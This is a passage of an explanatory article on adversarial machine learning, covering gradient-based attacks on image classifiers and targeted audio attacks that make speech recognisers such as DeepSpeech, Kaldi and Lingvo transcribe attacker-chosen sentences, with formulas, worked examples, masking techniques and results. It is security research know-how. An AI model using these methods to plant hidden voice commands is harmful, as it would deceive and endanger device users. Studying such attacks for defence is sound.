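# Adversarial attacks that force chosen sentences from speech recognisers and chosen states on reinforcement-learning agents

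## Background: adversarial inputs, recognisers and policies

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or a particular output the attacker wants, usually while the input still seems normal to people. The best-known targets are image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. If an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda, the classifier returns "gibbon", though people still see a panda. Speech recognisers, which turn sound into text, and reinforcement-learning agents, which choose sequences of actions in a game or on a robot, now mostly use neural networks too, and attackers can alter their inputs in the same way. Instead of a single label, a speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, and an agent outputs a long run of actions in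 which each one changes the situation for the next.

Adversarial inputs predate deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, mentions attacks from 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that altered the network's answer, though one would expect a network that recognises objects well to be unaffected by such small changes. In one demonstration, they took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich".

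They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable, 51% were still classified correctly. The adversarial changes were about a sixteenth as large but reduced accuracy to 0%, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the original input, x, so that the model receives x + δ. The budget, ε, is the limit on the size of δ. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three measures of size in wide use: the number of pixels that change (L0), the Euclidean length of δ (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). They concede that none matches human perception perfectly.

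A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular output t that the attacker chose. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Targeted attacks mostly follow one pattern:

minimise over δ: loss(x + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss is a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches t. The term λ‖δ‖ penalises large perturbations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Many attacks use only the penalty or only the budget. With λ = 0, the attacker accepts any δ within the budget that works; without a budget, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that works. A further constraint keeps x + δ a valid input, for example by keeping every pixel between black and white. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead maximise the loss on the correct output.

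To bring the loss down, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters (how steeply, and in which direction, the loss changes with each of them) and nudges the parameters downhill. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. If the gradient at some pixel is positive, brightening that pixel would raise the loss, so the attacker darkens it. If the gradient is negative, the attacker brightens it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this once, for all pixels together, and move each pixel by exactly ε however steep its gradient. They call this the fast gradient sign method. In its targeted form it reads:

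x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t))

Their own version is untargeted, so it has a plus sign and uses the correct label in place of t. With ε = .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, they changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph from panda to gibbon. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) reprint the picture in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of .25, they got a stronger type of network to misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

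Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs x, with weights w. Changing x to x + δ changes the sum by w·δ. If each element of δ is ε times the sign of the matching weight, every contribution is positive and the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has n = 268,203. If every weight has size .01 and ε stays at .007, the sum shifts by about 19. If the signs of δ are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel and a typical shift is about .04.

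From this they concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The evidence is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea directly and found evidence against it. The original and adversarial images lay in different linear regions of the network, and there was more non-linearity along the fast-gradient direction than along a random one. But when Carlini and Wagner moved step by step from an image to its adversarial version, the target label's score rose almost in a straight line. Both results can hold, since a path with many slight bends can be nearly straight overall. Theorists are still working on why image networks have this weakness, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), but the method works whichever explanation is right.

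A single gradient step is crude because the gradient changes as the input changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents projected gradient descent as a more powerful variant of the one-step attack. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

The Carlini-Wagner method searches for a very small δ. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is the highest score of any other label minus the target's score, or zero if that difference is negative. Once the target label is ahead, f is zero and the remaining optimisation steps only shrink δ. Carlini and Wagner search for a good constant c in 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. Their method succeeded on 100% of images against networks trained with defensive distillation, a technique that had cut the success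 rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In an extreme case, they made a large ImageNet classifier give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### Access, transfer and universal perturbations

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a no-box attacker sees only the inputs. (Usage varies: Vassilev and colleagues also count an attacker with no knowledge at all as black-box.)

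An attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient. Yuan and colleagues describe a method that queries the model with one pixel slightly raised, then slightly lowered, and divides the difference in output by the difference in pixel value. Doing this for every pixel takes many queries, though Vassilev and colleagues note that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

The alternative is transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. An attacker can exploit transfer by training a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and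 sending the resulting examples to the victim. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), this method produced misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google, after only 800 queries. Those rates count any wrong label as a success, so they give little indication of how often a label of the attacker's choice would transfer.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many inputs, including inputs the attacker has never seen. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) build one by going through a set of images in turn. Whenever the current δ fails on an image, they add the smallest change that alters the image's label, then shrink the result to fit the size limit. They repeat this until δ works on enough of the set. With 10,000 images and a maximum change of 10 per pixel (the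 largest pixel value in an image averages about 250), the resulting perturbations changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on the network. A perturbation computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than 53% of labels on each of the five others. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still worked on over 30% of unseen images. These attacks are untargeted, although the altered images tended to receive one of a few dominant labels, which nobody had chosen in advance.

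### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A speech recogniser starts from a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the air pressure at a microphone. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, a recogniser whose input has 16,000 samples a second. Its first stage splits the waveform into 50 frames a second and measures the strength of different frequencies in each frame. A neural network then processes the frames in order, keeping a memory of earlier ones, and for each frame gives a probability distribution over 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no character.

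Decoding turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in every frame, merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. If the most likely symbols are c, c, blank, a, a, t, the transcript is "cat". The blank also separates double letters. Without a blank between them, the two l's of "hello" would merge. Beam-search decoding keeps several candidate phrases and picks the most probable one after combining different alignments, or ways of spreading the phrase over the frames. Training with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) likewise scores a transcript by summing over all its alignments.

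Other recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, use an autoregressive decoder. An encoder converts the audio into vectors, and the decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability distribution for each token from the audio and the tokens already written, and stops when it produces a special end token. The corresponding loss for a target sentence is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the audio and the target tokens before it.

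The two designs pose somewhat different problems for an attacker. In a CTC model, the number of frames limits the length of the transcript, to 50 characters a second in DeepSpeech, and the symbol chosen in one frame does not affect the distributions for the others. In an autoregressive model, the number of tokens is not tied to the number of frames, but an early wrong token changes the distribution for every token after it.

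### How an agent acts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent controls one of two paddles that bat a ball across a screen. The state is the full situation of the game, including the positions of the ball and paddles and how the ball is moving. The observation is what the agent receives, here the image on the screen. An action moves the paddle up or down. The policy, written π, maps observations to actions, and in the cases covered here it is a neural network. The agent gets a reward of +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the game, r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_L, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one stretch of play.

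An attacker who falsifies observations changes what the policy sees without changing the state of the game. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) shows that the effect of such an attack depends heavily on timing. At step 84 of a Pong game, a small perturbation changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent went on to miss the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. Causing a wrong action is therefore a poor measure of success. The attacker wants to lower the agent's return or, in a targeted attack, to bring about a particular state some number of steps later.

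### Counting the possible outputs

An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels. Five seconds of speech at 50 frames a second is 250 frames. A speech recogniser assigns each frame one of 28 symbols, so there are 28²⁵⁰ possible labellings, or about 10³⁶². An agent playing an Atari game chooses among up to 18 joystick and button actions at each step, so 40 steps allow up to 18⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁵⁰. Judging by these counts, forcing a chosen sentence or a chosen sequence of actions looks far harder than forcing a label.

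These counts make the attack look harder than it is. Many labellings collapse into the same sentence. Five seconds of speech might plausibly be 60 characters long, and there are about 10⁸⁶ strings of that length if each character is a letter or a space. Many action sequences also end in the same state, and an attacker who only cares about the state can use any of them. More importantly, an attacker with gradients can use the loss for a target sentence to find a direction in which to change the whole recording at once, instead of trying outputs one at a time. The computation this takes grows with the length of the recording and the target sentence, but doesn't depend on how many other sentences are possible.

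An attacker of a speech recogniser has fewer input values to change for each output they must control. Five seconds of audio contain 80,000 samples, or 320 for each frame whose symbol must match the attacker's target, while a 299-by-299 image has 268,203 numbers that the attacker can use to change one label. This comparison is rough, because the network's memory lets a change in one frame influence others.

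Forcing an agent to take a single action is much like forcing a classifier to output a chosen label, with 18 choices instead of 1,000. Forcing the agent into a chosen state is harder because the attacker has to know which actions lead there. The policy's gradient holds no information about this, since the result of each action depends on the game. If the perturbation at step 3 of a 40-step plan fails, the agent ends up in a state the attacker did not plan for, and the attacker has to plan the remaining 37 steps again.

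## Making a speech recogniser write a chosen sentence

Before 2018, attackers could make a recogniser write a chosen sentence only by synthesising a new, strange-sounding noise. Nobody had shown how to get an arbitrary sentence by slightly changing an ordinary recording, and one team that tried concluded that speech was much harder to attack this way than images.

### Attacks before 2018

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes sounds that a device accepts as a spoken command but that people struggle to understand. For their black-box attack, the researchers started with a normal spoken command. A program measured the features of the sound that recognisers typically use and rebuilt a noisy sound from those features alone. The researchers then adjusted the program's four settings by hand, looking for a version that a phone still accepted but people could no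 longer understand.

The researchers played normal and mangled versions of three commands to two phones from about three metres away, over background noise. The phones correctly interpreted 85% of the normal commands and 60% of the mangled ones, while people understood 81% and 41% respectively. The results varied widely between commands. Mangling "OK Google" reduced human understanding from 89% to 22% but didn't make the phones less accurate. For "call 911", 94% of listeners' transcriptions of the mangled version had the right meaning, more than for the normal version, even though the researchers had chosen that clip because they thought it was unintelligible.

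Their white-box attack, on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, was much more effective. Sphinx is an older type of recogniser that uses statistical models instead of a neural network to match each frame of sound to a phoneme (a basic speech sound). They translated the command into phonemes and used gradient descent to find a sound for each frame in turn. Each 410-sample frame shared 250 samples with the one before, so they could choose only the other 160. They also used as few as four frames per phoneme, where normal speech might use a dozen, because Sphinx recognises such hurried speech far better than people do. To make the sound survive a loudspeaker, they played and re-recorded it during the search, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then recognised that command in 82 of 100 playings from half a metre away. People made 377 attempts to transcribe commands of this kind, and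 only one had the right meaning.

Anyone nearby would still hear an odd noise. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tried instead to alter existing speech so slightly that people would notice nothing. They wanted to attack the word error rate directly. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the true transcript. It changes in jumps as words flip from right to wrong, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced it with

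Houdini loss = P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · WER(ŷ, y)

Here y is the true transcript, ŷ is the transcript the recogniser currently gives, g is the recogniser's score for a transcript, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, so the product has a gradient. As the wrong transcript's score rises further above the true transcript's, the probability approaches 1 and the product approaches the word error rate.

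This worked well for untargeted attacks. On a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, with the smallest budget tested, it produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as an attack using the ordinary CTC training loss. In a listening test with about 100 people, listeners could tell only 53.73% of the altered clips from the originals, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Google Voice also mistranscribed some altered clips when the researchers played them to a phone, turning "Her bearing was graceful and animated" into "Mary was grateful then admitted".

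Targeted attacks went less well. If the target sounded very different from the original, the recogniser made mistakes but didn't write the target. If the two sounded alike, the output was closer to the target but still didn't match it. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the recogniser wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech recognisers than for visual systems.

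The visual systems they had in mind were pose estimators, which locate a person's joints in a photograph, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel, rather than ordinary classifiers. Both have a huge number of possible outputs, yet the same team had made a segmentation network output the outline of a cartoon minion when given a street scene. So the number of possible outputs alone could not explain the difficulty with speech.

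### Setting up the attack

The following year, Carlini and Wagner, who had both worked on hidden voice commands, showed that the difficulty with speech came from the earlier attack methods. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a state-of-the-art recogniser at the time. In one published demonstration, they slightly changed a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

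The attacker has white-box access and feeds the altered file directly into the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. An attack counts as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly, so a single misspelling is a failure. This test is much stricter than one that only requires the output to move closer to the target.

They measure the perturbation in decibels, a logarithmic scale of loudness, relative to the original recording:

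dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀|xᵢ|

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording. Each 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is 10% of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is 1%. Only the loudest sample of each signal counts, so a brief click and a constant hiss with the same peak get the same score, although they sound different. The measure also does not account for auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one. Carlini and Wagner accept that the measure may be imperfect, but argue that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible.

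Ideally, the attacker would find the quietest δ that makes the transcript of x + δ equal to the target t. Gradient descent can't use that condition directly, because the transcript either matches or doesn't, so the attacker again needs a smooth loss. Such a loss is easy to build for an image classifier, which scores each label, but DeepSpeech scores only single characters in single frames, so the attacker first has to combine those scores into one for the whole sentence.

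### The CTC loss

Connectionist temporal classification, which Graves and colleagues (2006) introduced for training, provides such a score. Write yⁱ(s) for the probability of symbol s in frame i. The probability of one alignment π is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of the sentence t is the sum over all the alignments that spell it:

P(t) = Σ_π Πᵢ yⁱ(πᵢ)

CTC loss = −log P(t)

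For a 50-character sentence spread over 100 frames, the sum has around 10⁴⁰ terms, one for each alignment (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). The algorithm doesn't have to list them all. If two alignments have reached the same point in the sentence by the same frame, they can continue in the same ways, so the algorithm adds their probabilities and carries only the total forward. The number of totals is roughly the number of frames times twice the number of characters. Because the calculation consists of sums and products, it has a derivative with respect to every probability in every frame.

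A tiny example shows how an attacker uses this. Suppose a recording has two frames and the only symbols are a, b and the blank. The network gives them probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in frame 1 and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in frame 2. Three alignments spell "a": a then a, a then blank, and blank then a. The probability of "a" is therefore

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The same calculation gives 0.66 for "b", so the recogniser writes "b". The attacker wants "a", which has a CTC loss of −ln 0.15, or 1.90.

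The derivatives show where to push. Raising the probability of a in frame 1 by a small amount raises P("a") by 0.7 times that amount, because an a in frame 1 can combine with either an a (0.1) or a blank (0.6) in frame 2. The same change in frame 2 has an effect of only 0.3 times its size. Suppose the attacker finds a perturbation that moves frame 1 to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and leaves frame 2 alone. The probabilities of all five possible transcripts then change as follows:

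| Transcript | Alignments that spell it | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a" | a a; a blank; blank a | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| "b" | b b; b blank; blank b | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| "ab" | a b | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| "ba" | b a | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| nothing | blank blank | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The loss falls to −ln 0.43, or 0.84, and the recogniser now writes "a". The attacker did not have to choose among the three alignments. The gradient pointed mostly towards "a then blank" because the network already gave the blank a high probability in frame 2.

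### From the loss back to the waveform

In a real attack, the attacker can't set these probabilities directly and has to change the waveform. The waveform passes through a preprocessing stage, the mel-frequency cepstrum, which turns each frame of sound into a short list of numbers, and then through the network. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini and colleagues describe the preprocessing as essentially C · log(B‖Ax‖²), where A, B and C are fixed matrices. Roughly, A measures the strength of each frequency, B groups the frequencies into bands, and C compresses the result. Matrix multiplication, squaring and logarithms all have derivatives, so Carlini and Wagner could apply the chain rule from the loss back through the network and the preprocessing to each sample of the waveform.

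They also change the whole recording at once, whereas the attack on Sphinx built its sound one frame at a time. This suits DeepSpeech's recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames. The gradient for the whole recording includes each sample's effect on everything that follows, while an attacker who works frame by frame can't go back and correct an earlier frame.

Keeping the perturbation quiet takes some care. The decibel measure depends on the largest sample alone, and optimisation against a measure of this kind tends to oscillate instead of settling: as one peak comes down, another takes its place. So they minimise the total energy of the perturbation and put a separate limit, τ, on its peak:

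minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c sets how much weight the target sentence gets relative to quietness. The attacker starts with a large τ and runs gradient descent until the recogniser writes the target, then lowers τ and continues, repeating this until the search no longer finds a solution. The search uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for at most 5,000 steps.

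The attack needs many small steps. When Carlini and Wagner tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, it could garble a transcript but not force a chosen one. In the example they plot, the loss at first falls faster in the fast-gradient direction than in the direction of the successful adversarial example, but it soon levels off far above the value the attack needs. They attribute this to the preprocessing and the many rounds of recurrent computation, which make the output respond to the sound very non-linearly. This counts against extending Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation from images to speech, because DeepSpeech is vulnerable even though a straight step along the initial gradient doesn't reach the target.

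It may also help explain why the earlier targeted attack fell short, but the two papers differ in recogniser, loss and optimisation procedure, and neither shows which of these differences mattered.

### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences. For each clip they picked ten wrong transcripts at random, excluding only those that were impossible to produce from the clip, such as sentences with more characters than the clip has frames. All 1,000 attacks succeeded.

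The average perturbation was −31 dB, so its peak was about 2.8% of the signal's. The paper compares this to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Its abstract calls the altered audio "over 99.9% similar" to the original without defining similarity. The 99.9% may be the same figure expressed as power, since 0.028 squared is about 0.0008, or 0.08%.

The loudness of the perturbations varied widely around the average, with a 95% interval from −15 dB to −45 dB, or from about 18% of the signal's peak down to 0.6%. A perturbation at the loud end of that range would be easy to hear in a quiet clip. The paper describes the changes as nearly inaudible and invites readers to listen, but unlike Cisse and colleagues' paper, it reports no listening test. The 100% success rate is well established for DeepSpeech, but the evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes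 is weaker.

Longer targets were only slightly harder. Each extra character added about 0.1 dB to the perturbation, or 1.2% in amplitude, while multiplying the number of possible strings of letters and spaces by 27. A target that is 50 characters longer has about 10⁷¹ times as many alternatives but needs a perturbation less than twice as large, so the number of possible sentences hardly affects the difficulty.

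The attack was easier with longer original recordings and harder with longer target sentences. The two effects seemed about equal in size, but the evidence for this was not statistically significant. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card. Running ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes per attack.

### A second stage for quieter perturbations

Minimising the CTC loss makes the perturbation louder than necessary. The loss reaches zero only when the target sentence has a probability of 1, but the recogniser writes the target as soon as it is more probable than the alternatives. In the two-frame example, the recogniser already wrote "a" when the loss was 0.84, and gradient descent would keep raising the probability of "a". If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX", the attacker can still lower the loss by making the A more like an A.

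Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage with a different loss. In each frame, where t is now the symbol the attacker wants in that frame, it is

ℓ(y, t) = max( max over t′ ≠ t of y(t′) − y(t), 0 )

This is the same kind of loss as in their attack on images, now applied frame by frame. Once the wanted symbol leads in a frame, that frame no longer influences the search. (Both the preprint and the published version print the two terms the other way round. Minimising that formula would reward frames in which the wanted symbol is behind, which contradicts the authors' own explanation.)

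To use this loss, the attacker must know which symbol to aim for in each frame, so the attack needs a fixed alignment. Trying every alignment would take far too long. Instead, the attacker first runs the CTC attack and reads off the most likely symbol in each frame of the result. That sequence becomes the fixed alignment. The second stage then starts from the perturbation already found and minimises

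‖δ‖² + Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓᵢ(x + δ, πᵢ)

with a peak limit τ as before. Each character gets its own weight, cᵢ, because some characters are harder to force than others. A single weight would have to be large enough for the most stubborn character, and the attacker would then spend too much on all the easy ones.

The second stage lowered the average perturbation level from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cuts the peak by more than half, to about 1.3% of the signal's peak. However, these quieter perturbations work reliably only against greedy decoding, which takes the top symbol in each frame. Against beam search, which combines alignments, the transcript often came closer to the target but didn't match it.

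The two-frame example shows why. With "a then blank" as the fixed alignment, the attacker only needs the symbol a to lead narrowly in frame 1. Suppose the second stage relaxes the perturbation until the frame 1 probabilities are 0.46 for a, 0.44 for b and 0.10 for blank. Greedy decoding still gives "a", and the new loss is zero. But summing over alignments gives "a" a probability of only 0.33 and "b" 0.43, so beam search would write "b". This happens because b is nearly as likely as a in frame 1 and much more likely in frame 2. The CTC loss had protected against this by counting every alignment.

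Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, found that over 55% of the time in attacks on DeepSpeech went on the last three single-character edits needed to turn the transcript into the target, and 32% on the last one alone. At that stage, only the stretches of audio behind the remaining wrong characters still need work. Their attack finds those stretches and gives the perturbation there extra weight while the search is still running, without waiting for a first successful example. They report that it works against both beam search and greedy decoding.

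They also left a quarter of the samples untouched. On randomly chosen target phrases, their attack succeeded every time, took 251 seconds on average, and reached a distortion of about −47 dB. They compare this time with 3,600 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but that figure is for producing one example at a time. The earlier attack needed only a few minutes per example in batches of ten, so the gain in speed is much less clear. The lower distortion is a more convincing improvement, at 0.5% of the signal's peak instead of 1.3%.

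### Dense text, music and silence

Ordinary speech comes to roughly 12 characters a second, and DeepSpeech can output up to 50. Carlini and Wagner found they could force text at the maximum rate, so a short clip can produce a passage too long for anyone to have spoken in that time. At this rate every frame has to carry its own character, so only one alignment is possible and the attacker no longer has to choose one. But the attacker also has no spare frames, and the average perturbation rose to −18 dB, or about 13% of the signal's peak.

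The original recording doesn't have to contain speech. "Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" describes altering five-second clips of classical music so that DeepSpeech transcribes them as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 steps of gradient descent, compared with 5,000 for speech recordings, and a louder perturbation, at −20 dB on average. In one example, a four-second excerpt from a Bach cello suite, DeepSpeech outputs no text for the original and "speech can be embedded in music" for the altered version. This gives an attacker an advantage over the hidden commands of 2016, because a listener hears music with some added noise and has little reason to suspect a command.

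The attack can also hide speech by making the recogniser write nothing. The ordinary method works with an empty target, but treating any run of blanks and spaces as silence works slightly better. The loss in each frame is then the gap between the highest-scoring letter and the higher-scoring of the blank and the space, or zero if no letter scores above both. (The paper prints this formula with its terms reversed too.) Silence was the easiest target, and a perturbation below −45 dB, or less than 0.6% of the signal's peak, was enough to erase any phrase.

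This result helps explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so an attacker can keep a sequence that nearly spells the target and silence the rest with a small perturbation. In a short recording, the attacker has to turn sounds into characters they don't resemble, which takes a louder perturbation.

### How fragile the examples are

The quietest perturbations are easy to disrupt because the attacker shrinks them until they only just work, which leaves no margin for further change. Adding a little random noise to each sample of an adversarial recording stops the recogniser from producing the target transcript, even when the same noise leaves the transcripts of normal recordings unchanged.

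A louder perturbation can make an attack somewhat more robust to distortion. Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation, which optimises the perturbation for its average success under many random distortions. The resulting examples still worked under random noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude.

MP3 compression also made the attack harder, because its rounding steps have no useful gradient. The researchers compressed the recording before computing the loss, then calculated the gradient as if compression had left the sound unchanged. Any single gradient computed this way is probably wrong, but over many steps the errors average out well enough for the attack to work. To survive compression, the added perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, which is more than five times the amplitude.

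With both methods, when the researchers played their examples through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded them with a microphone, the recogniser no longer produced the target transcripts. They acknowledged that this limited the real-world threat. Within the year, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) proposed a method designed for over-the-air playback.

The experiments also covered only one recogniser, DeepSpeech, and the attacker knew all of its parameters. Carlini and Wagner expected black-box versions of the attack to follow, as they had for images, but they did not test whether an example made for DeepSpeech would fool other recognisers. DeepSpeech now belongs to an earlier generation, and the attack's 100% success rate against it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on recognisers with autoregressive decoders, such as Whisper.

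## Inaudible, over-the-air and black-box attacks on recognisers

The attack on DeepSpeech had three practical problems: its perturbations were audible, it failed over the air, and it required the recogniser's parameters. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers overcame each problem on some recogniser, but rarely two of them together. Two attacks from June 2026 partly work on recognisers whose parameters the attacker has never seen, but they can only garble the transcript, not replace it with a chosen sentence.

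### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A loud tone hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency, an effect called auditory masking. The masking threshold is the level a sound must reach before people notice it, and it varies with frequency and from moment to moment. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. An attacker can put the perturbation in those parts.

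In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues brought this idea to attacks on recognisers. They attacked Kaldi, a hybrid open-source recogniser in which a neural network estimates which speech sounds each frame contains and an older statistical model assembles the sounds into words. They used MP3's model of hearing to compute the masking threshold for every moment and frequency of a recording. During gradient descent, they shrank the gradient where the perturbation came close to the threshold and set it to zero where the perturbation exceeded the threshold by more than an allowance, λ. Before the descent, they found the alignment of the target sentence that best fitted the existing sounds, so that the attack had less to change.

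The attack was much less accurate with a smaller allowance. After 500 steps on speech recordings, the word error rate measured against the attacker's target was about 2% without any threshold, 11% with an allowance of 40 dB, and 138% with no allowance. The last figure was so high partly because Kaldi could still transcribe words from the original sentence. With up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact target in 91% to 98% of attempts, depending on the setting. The attacker fed every file directly into the recogniser.

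In a listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered clips with almost the same word error rate (12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered clips), and nobody heard the hidden sentence. But when listeners compared the altered clips directly with the originals, they usually rated the originals higher, so the added noise was easier to notice than the hidden words.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the masking threshold part of the loss. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and measured the strength of every frequency in each window. The peaks that people could hear in a quiet room count as maskers. Each masker raises the threshold around its own frequency, with a slope on either side. Adding these contributions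 to the threshold for hearing in silence gives θ(k), the masking threshold at frequency k. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation at that frequency, on the same decibel scale, the loss is

masking loss = average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

total loss = loss(x + δ, t) + α · masking loss

Suppose the threshold at some frequency is 50 dB. A perturbation of 45 dB there adds nothing to the sum, while one of 58 dB adds 8. Gradient descent therefore moves the perturbation away from frequencies where people would hear it and towards frequencies where the recording masks it. The perturbation can be fairly loud overall, as long as it stays under the threshold at each frequency.

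Minimising this loss from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while still fooling the network. Qin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. In the first, they ignored masking (α = 0) and looked for a small perturbation that produced the target, lowering the limit on its peak as Carlini and Wagner had done. In the second, they removed that limit and added the masking loss, with α starting at a small value such as 0.05. They raised α every 20 steps if the recogniser still wrote the target, to make the perturbation harder to hear, and lowered it every 50 steps if the recogniser did not.

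They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser with an autoregressive decoder, using 1,000 clips from audiobooks. The targets were full sentences of about the same length as the originals. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, while Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake. The 100% success rate on DeepSpeech was therefore not limited to CTC models.

Qin and colleagues also recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones. For comparison, the study included clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

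| Question to listeners | Masked attack | Carlini-Wagner attack | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this clip contain any noise? (answered yes) | 23% | 66% | 19% for unaltered clips |
| Which of these two clips is the original? (chose correctly) | 66% | 82% | 50% expected from guessing |
| Are these two clips identical? (answered yes) | 76% | 24% | 85% for the same clip played twice |

The first question is closest to a real attack, since a victim would have no original to compare with. On that question, the difference between masked and unaltered clips was not statistically significant. When people heard the clips side by side, they could still tell them apart somewhat better than chance. Masking therefore comes close to solving the problem of audibility for white-box attacks on files, but none of the masked examples worked when the researchers simulated playing them in a room.

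### What a room does to a perturbation

A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker, followed by many weaker copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. The room impulse response, h, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Every sample of a recording acts like a click of its own size, so the microphone receives the sum of all their echoes. This sum is a convolution:

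(x ∗ h)[n] = Σₖ h[k] · x[n − k]

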